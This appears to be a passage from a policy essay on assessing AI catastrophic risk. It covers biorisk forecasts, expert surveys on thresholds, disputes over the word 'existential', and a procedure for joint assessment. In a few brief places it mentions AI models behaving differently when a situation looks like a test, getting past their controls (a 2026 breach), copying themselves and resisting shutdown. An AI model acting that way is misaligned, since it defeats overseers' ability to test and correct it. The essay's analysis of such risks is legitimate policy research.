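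Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of concerning biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The users in all five were scientists. Five cases from one company aren't enough to estimate how often scientists use AI for such research, but a trial with novices can't show how much AI helps a trained scientist.

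### The forecasts

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities. The table below shows the median expert's answers. Its last column multiplies the increase in probability by 100,000 deaths.

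| Scenario | Chance in 2028 | Increase | Added expected deaths per year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 1,200 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 950 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 100 |

For the safeguards in the last row, developers would have to keep their AI models under their own control and protect them against misuse, and companies that make synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, shows that these safeguards reduce the 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract by Williams and colleagues could suggest that they reduce the 1.5%, because it gives the 0.4% straight after that figure.

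If the probabilities are right, the death figures are lower bounds, because every epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people. Righetti's figure for added expected deaths is 12,000 a year, ten times the 1,200, even though the increase in probability is slightly smaller. This is mainly because Righetti assumes a larger epidemic, with 2.5 million deaths.

Even Righetti's figure may understate the average. A 1.05% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to about 26,000 expected deaths a year, but the report gives 14,000 for the scenario with AI help. The 14,000 appears to be the median of the simulations rather than the average.

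The 1.5% is hard to use as an estimate of the current risk. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts were imagining a more distant world in which AI had probably improved in other ways too. Learning that AI had passed the test so early might make them think the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

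A follow-up survey supports this second reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts about the laboratory trial after AI had matched the virologists. The respondents' median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The evidence is only suggestive, because they were a different group and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

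Parry and colleagues also checked the respondents' judgment against a real result. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists did worst, predicting 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

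Their estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a two-hundredfold gap. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after they had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. Some people may simply have moved towards the group, so agreement alone doesn't show that the new estimates are better.

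Respondents said how a repeat of the trial could change their estimates again. If it found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A government that paid for the repeat would know beforehand roughly how these forecasters would interpret the result.

### The three results side by side

| | Capability threshold | Pathway and trials | Expected harm |
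|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tests of one model and expert judgment | Past cases, interviews and trials | Probabilities from experts and forecasters |
| Time taken | A new judgment for each major model | About a year of interviews for Righetti's report; eight weeks in the laboratory and six months until publication for the trial | One survey, with a follow-up three months later in the later study |
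| Output | "Crossed", "not crossed" or "can't rule it out" | A list of stages, with evidence for a few | At least 1,200 added deaths a year, if the median expert is right |
| What a decision-maker can do with it | Choose a model's safeguards before release | Decide which stage to block or study next | Compare the value of safeguards with their cost |
| What stays in dispute | How much help is "meaningful" | Whether laboratory skill still stops novices | How many people would try, and how many would die |

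Anthropic's executives could use the threshold immediately. A health minister could do little with "CB-1", because it doesn't indicate whether the country should spend more on DNA screening or on hospitals. The forecasts are more useful for that decision. By their estimate, the two safeguards together would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if AI helps half of non-experts. At $13 million per death, the standard US figure, that is worth about $11 billion a year. A minister who thought the experts had overestimated the risk tenfold could divide by ten and check whether the safeguards would still be worth their cost.

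In practice, each method used parts of the others. Anthropic used uplift trials to judge its threshold, Righetti turned a pathway into expected deaths, and the forecasters estimated risk assuming that AI had passed a capability test. A weak test can therefore affect all three results. If the troubleshooting test overstates how much AI helps people in a laboratory, a developer may misjudge the threshold and forecasters may overestimate the number of deaths.

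The forecasts also conflict with other experts' answers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights the 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 that the Delphi study's specialists gave AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 2.5% a year. This is roughly six times the 0.4% that the institute's experts gave with safeguards, even though the institute's death threshold is a tenth of the Delphi study's. The Delphi category includes cyberattacks and purely financial losses, which could explain some of the gap, but nobody has asked both groups the same question.

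### Whether anyone needed the word "existential"

None of the three methods required agreement on what counts as catastrophic or existential. The institute's forecasters answered a question about 100,000 deaths, and the laboratory researchers counted completed tasks. Anthropic's policy mentions existential threats when it explains "catastrophic", but Anthropic's staff could judge how much a model helps a novice without deciding whether an epidemic would threaten humanity's future.

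Using a smaller event probably also reduced disagreement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier, biorisk experts put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.8%, about a fourfold difference. For extinction, the figures were 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. The experts apparently expected about one in three such catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. Most of their dispute was therefore about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe, which doesn't affect the decision to screen DNA orders.

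Someone who cares mainly about extinction would still need a separate question about it.

A different label, "severe harm", did cause confusion. Righetti concludes that 12,000 added expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, would meet OpenAI's definition of the term. But that definition describes the size of a harm, regardless of its probability. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would qualify even if its chance were one in a billion. The 12,000 expected deaths could also come from many accidents that are each too small to qualify. To use the $100 billion figure, a regulator would need a limit on expected harm, which OpenAI's definition doesn't provide.

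### Why loss of human control may be different

Biological weapons are a relatively favorable case for all three methods. Assessors have records of past attacks, laboratory accidents and natural epidemics. They can also estimate the risk without AI as a baseline and then ask how much AI adds to it. Loss of human control over AI has no such baseline, because it can't happen without AI.

Trials are also harder for loss of control. To test how much AI helps novices, researchers can randomly give it to half of a group and count how many people finish a task, and the novices have little reason to hide their skill. A loss-of-control trial tests the AI itself, which may behave differently when the situation looks like a test.

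The forecasters in the biology study could at least agree on the event, since almost everyone thinks an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is bad and health officials could roughly count the deaths. People disagree about whether losing control to an AI would be a harm if nobody died, and it might be unclear for years whether control had been lost. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach may eventually provide a record of how often models get past their controls. That record would help with the first steps of the pathway but would be very weak evidence about how often people would fail to regain control.

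## Getting people who dispute the labels to accept one assessment

An AI risk assessment is of little use if the people who have to act on it reject it because of its vocabulary. The word "existential" is more likely than most to cause this, because some people hear it as a description of the stakes and others as a lobbying tactic.

### Why the words divide people

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that talk of existential risk is a tactic. He compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to dangers that haven't arrived yet. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on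 new language models, but none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praising voluntary rules for American companies.

Most of this evidence is about timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, splits the distraction argument into causal steps and finds a simpler explanation for one of them. The release of ChatGPT could have caused the surge of investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. However, the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from current harms.

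Other critics object to what the word leaves out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North chose which risk to call the most important. It also argues that neither their fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes well what AI could do in poorer countries. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the field of AI safety by catastrophic harm from future systems. Someone who studies biased hiring software may then conclude that the field's assessments don't apply to their work.

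Others think avoiding the word hides the largest stakes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to an editorial in which the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An airline can accept a small chance of losing a suitcase but not the same chance of losing the aircraft. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

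An assessor can satisfy Price without using the disputed word by keeping a separate entry for "no living humans remain". Kayser-Bril might reply that the entry would still draw attention away from present harms, a claim researchers can partly test.

### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how much they would matter.

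The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
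| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment for the many predictions they tested, and it goes against the distraction claim. The −0.42 supports the claim but narrowly misses significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

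The experiments measured what people thought soon after reading a few headlines, not what a newspaper prints over a year or how a ministry divides its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, says the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects institutions, including their funding and regulatory attention. Participants could also rate one concern higher without rating another lower, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign more of them to one risk without taking them from another. So an assessor has fairly good evidence that an extinction entry won't make ordinary readers indifferent to biased software, but much less evidence about how it would affect an agency's priorities.

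### The same measure for different reasons

People who will never agree about the words may still agree about what to do. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures on law in divided societies, Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People settle on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it, and leave out their deeper principles. For example, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems might otherwise become unstable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

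Sunstein, a legal scholar, also describes agreements in which people accept an abstract phrase but disagree about what it requires. American legislators have told agencies to provide "a margin of safety" and left officials to decide how much. A law against "catastrophic risk" that gives no figure is the same kind of agreement. A 60-mile-an-hour speed limit is much easier to apply, and drivers can accept it without sharing a theory of punishment.

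*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy, where some researchers focus on present harms and others on more advanced future systems. Both groups could support rules against AI-made disinformation. The first would want to protect voters now, and the second would worry that a society that can't tell what is true will handle later dangers badly. As a precedent, Stix and Maas cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed closely on concrete policy goals, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defenses. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result.

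A more recent case is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which two opposed groups wrote together in November 2025. One group, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to transform the world within a decade. The other group includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change like that from earlier technologies and think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Both groups support transparency and independent audits. Both also oppose letting AI control critical systems, so neither would let the contractor's agent control the valves at the chemical plant.

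Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. Suppose a neighbor of the plant, its insurer and someone who fears an AI takeover all support a yearly test of the automatic shutoff. One winter the shutoff fails the test, and repairing it means closing the only local source of water-treatment chemicals for three months. The neighbor wants the plant closed at once. The insurer wants to compare the cost of closure with the risk. The third person cares less about the shutoff than about removing AI agents from every plant in the country. Because they supported the test for different reasons, they now disagree about what to do.

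This is a serious objection, but the test still found the fault. The three could also have made a firmer agreement by deciding beforehand what would happen after a failure. They would then have argued before anyone had money at stake in a particular answer.

Stix and Maas also warn that settling quickly on one policy can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better one. They add that people may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible. Such an agreement removes the pressure on them to resolve their differences but doesn't produce a policy. Stix and Maas advise tying agreements to specific actions.

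### What experts accept about thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement on one such set of actions. In autumn 2024, the researchers, from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
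| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, should have different limits | 1.22 |
| A panel of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
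| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single limit for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

A threat model describes how a danger could lead to harm, so the 1.05 figure reflects support for tracing those pathways before setting a capability threshold. Outside verification received the strongest support, and people can favor it whether they fear extinction or fraud.

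The experts' −0.67 rating probably reflects opposition to a single limit rather than to limits in general. They gave 1.25 to having a limit for unacceptable risk and 1.22 to having separate limits for separate harms. These ratings are consistent with a severity scale that keeps deaths and money in separate columns.

An average of 0.00 could mean that nobody had a view or that supporters and opponents cancelled out. The strict rule wasn't among the five statements with the most neutral answers, so there was probably some real disagreement. Schuett and colleagues attribute the result mainly to unreliable risk estimates. The experts more strongly supported (1.49) having a company study a system further when it exceeds a risk threshold, which is easy to accept because it postpones the trade-off.

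Participants from private companies differed from the rest on several statements that would affect companies directly.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from a limit on risk | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Regulators should use computing power to pick out systems for scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
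| Models that anyone can download should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |

The second row matters most for assessors, because it describes Koessler and colleagues' method of working backwards from a limit on risk.

These comparisons rest on few people. Only 116 of the experts finished the survey, about 25 of them from the private sector. Around three in five lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. The experts also answered before California passed its law and before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The survey is good evidence that experts can agree on how to check a threshold, but weak evidence about where to set one.

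### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

If vocabulary or misunderstanding caused most of the dispute over extinction, a long and careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. It published the results in March 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

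For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", which are events, usually by 2030, that would change people's minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They all defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

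The skeptics' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the worried group's change had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from officials and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

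The groups disagreed more about the long run. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100, but the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as the death of half of humanity or widespread misery, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. They changed both the period and the list of harms, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

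The two groups' forecasts rested on different ideas about what counts as evidence. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. A demonstration of dangerous behavior would shift the skeptics' views more than another argument would. The Hugging Face breach in 2026 might have shifted some skeptics' views, although breaking out of a test falls far short of avoiding shutdown permanently.

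Twenty-two people chosen for their disagreement can't represent everyone, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few people changed their minds in the larger 2022 tournament either, despite incentives to share good arguments. Discussions between opponents can still be useful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said the answer was complicated, often because both sides had refined their theories.

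One of the skeptics wrote that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". That is right for a cheap safeguard, but if a measure costs a tenth of the world's income, the difference between 1% and 25% could easily determine whether it is worth adopting.

### The American debate in 2026

The debate in Washington in autumn 2026 shows how far groups can agree on measures without agreeing on the danger. On September 16, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Other signatories include Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

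The letter describes the risks as "catastrophic and plausibly existential", and the word "plausibly" lets a consumer group sign alongside people who think extinction is likely. The letter is also evidence against Kayser-Bril's account, at least as a general rule, because its signatories use existential language to demand the binding regulation that he says such language helps companies avoid.

Support for AI safeguards crosses party lines. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) cites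 a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and a smaller majority expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so many people evidently want guardrails without expecting AI to do them more harm than good.

| Who | View of the danger | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September letter | "Catastrophic and plausibly existential" | Binding standards and independent audits |
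| The *AI 2027* forecasters | AI may transform the world within a decade | Transparency and independent audits |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change; odds of extinction too unreliable to use | Transparency and independent audits |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A national emergency | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| President Trump, in mid-September | A "hoax" | No new regulation |

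The middle of this table shows an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support testing without agreeing on the reasons for it, but that agreement had not yet produced a law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive while Trump opposed regulation. Ten days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still divided over what to do.

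The agreement is likely to break down over two demands in the September letter. Its signatories want the government, not the companies, to set the standards, and they want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company could support independent tests and still oppose both demands. People would also have to agree on what happens when a model fails a test. Sanders would accept a long delay, but someone who thinks the danger is small would want to know what would be lost by waiting.

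### A procedure for a joint assessment

People who dispute the labels can still produce one assessment if they don't have to merge their beliefs. The steps below combine methods from earlier sections.

1. **Agree on the scale.** Before anyone estimates anything, the parties choose the units (deaths, money and time to recover), the period, and the baseline for comparison. Human extinction gets its own entry, which a skeptic can fill with a very small number.
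2. **Let each side add pathways.** Nobody may delete another side's pathway, though anyone may write an objection beside it.
3. **Record the estimates separately.** Each side gives a range and its reasons for each pathway.
4. **Test whether the decision changes.** For each measure under discussion, the parties check whether it is worth its cost on each side's estimates.

The second step needs people besides the usual developers and safety researchers, including those who would be harmed. In the thresholds survey, experts favored contributions from affected people (1.04) more than from the general public (0.66), though some warned that both often lack technical knowledge. But a nurse who doesn't understand neural networks can still report that nobody on the ward can work without the software.

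The third step needs separate records because an average can match nobody's view. The midpoint between the skeptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% is about 10%, which neither group believed. Where evidence is very thin, CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests recording two numbers, called belief and plausibility. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, your belief in rolling a star is 1 in 6 and its plausibility is 4 in 6. An AI assessor could write, "The evidence supports a chance of at least 1 in 10,000, and we can't rule out 1 in 100."

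An invented example shows how the fourth step works. A government is considering outside tests for every new frontier model, which would cost $500 million a year. It could also delay each release by six months, which would cost another $20 billion a year. Skeptics and worried experts agree that AI-assisted cyberattacks do $10 billion of damage a year. They disagree about the yearly chance that people lose control of an AI system and a million die. The skeptics say 1 in 100,000 and the worried experts say 1 in 100. At $13 million per death, the expected harm from losing control is $130 million a year for the skeptics and $130 billion for the worried experts. Both groups accept that testing would remove 10% of the total harm and the delay another 20%.

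| Measure | Cost per year | Harm prevented, by the skeptics' estimate | Harm prevented, by the worried experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $14 billion |
| Six-month delay | $20 billion | $2 billion | $28 billion |

Both sides should accept the tests without settling their argument about loss of control. The delay is justified only if the yearly chance of the disaster is above about 1 in 144. They still have to argue about that chance, but they now know roughly how far an estimate would have to move to change the decision.

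The parties could also disagree about how much the tests would achieve or how much weight to give future generations, and they can vary those inputs in the same way. If a decision changes only when someone counts future generations, the dispute is about values, and elected officials should settle it openly.

The procedure can't stop people from misstating their estimates. Anyone who knows the break-even point has a reason to report an estimate on the side that favors the decision they want, and a company that would pay for the delay has an obvious reason to understate the risk. The parties can make this harder by writing down their estimates and reasons before they see the costs, and by letting an outsider with no stake in the decision check the evidence.

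Where the two sides' estimates lead to different decisions, the government can adopt the measures both accept and set a date to review the rest. Each side should write down now what evidence by that date would change its estimate. For the delay, the skeptics might name a model that resists shutdown outside a test, and the worried experts might name several years of capable models that never try to. The agreement should also specify what happens if a model fails one of the tests before then, because the parties' different reasons will start to matter at that point.
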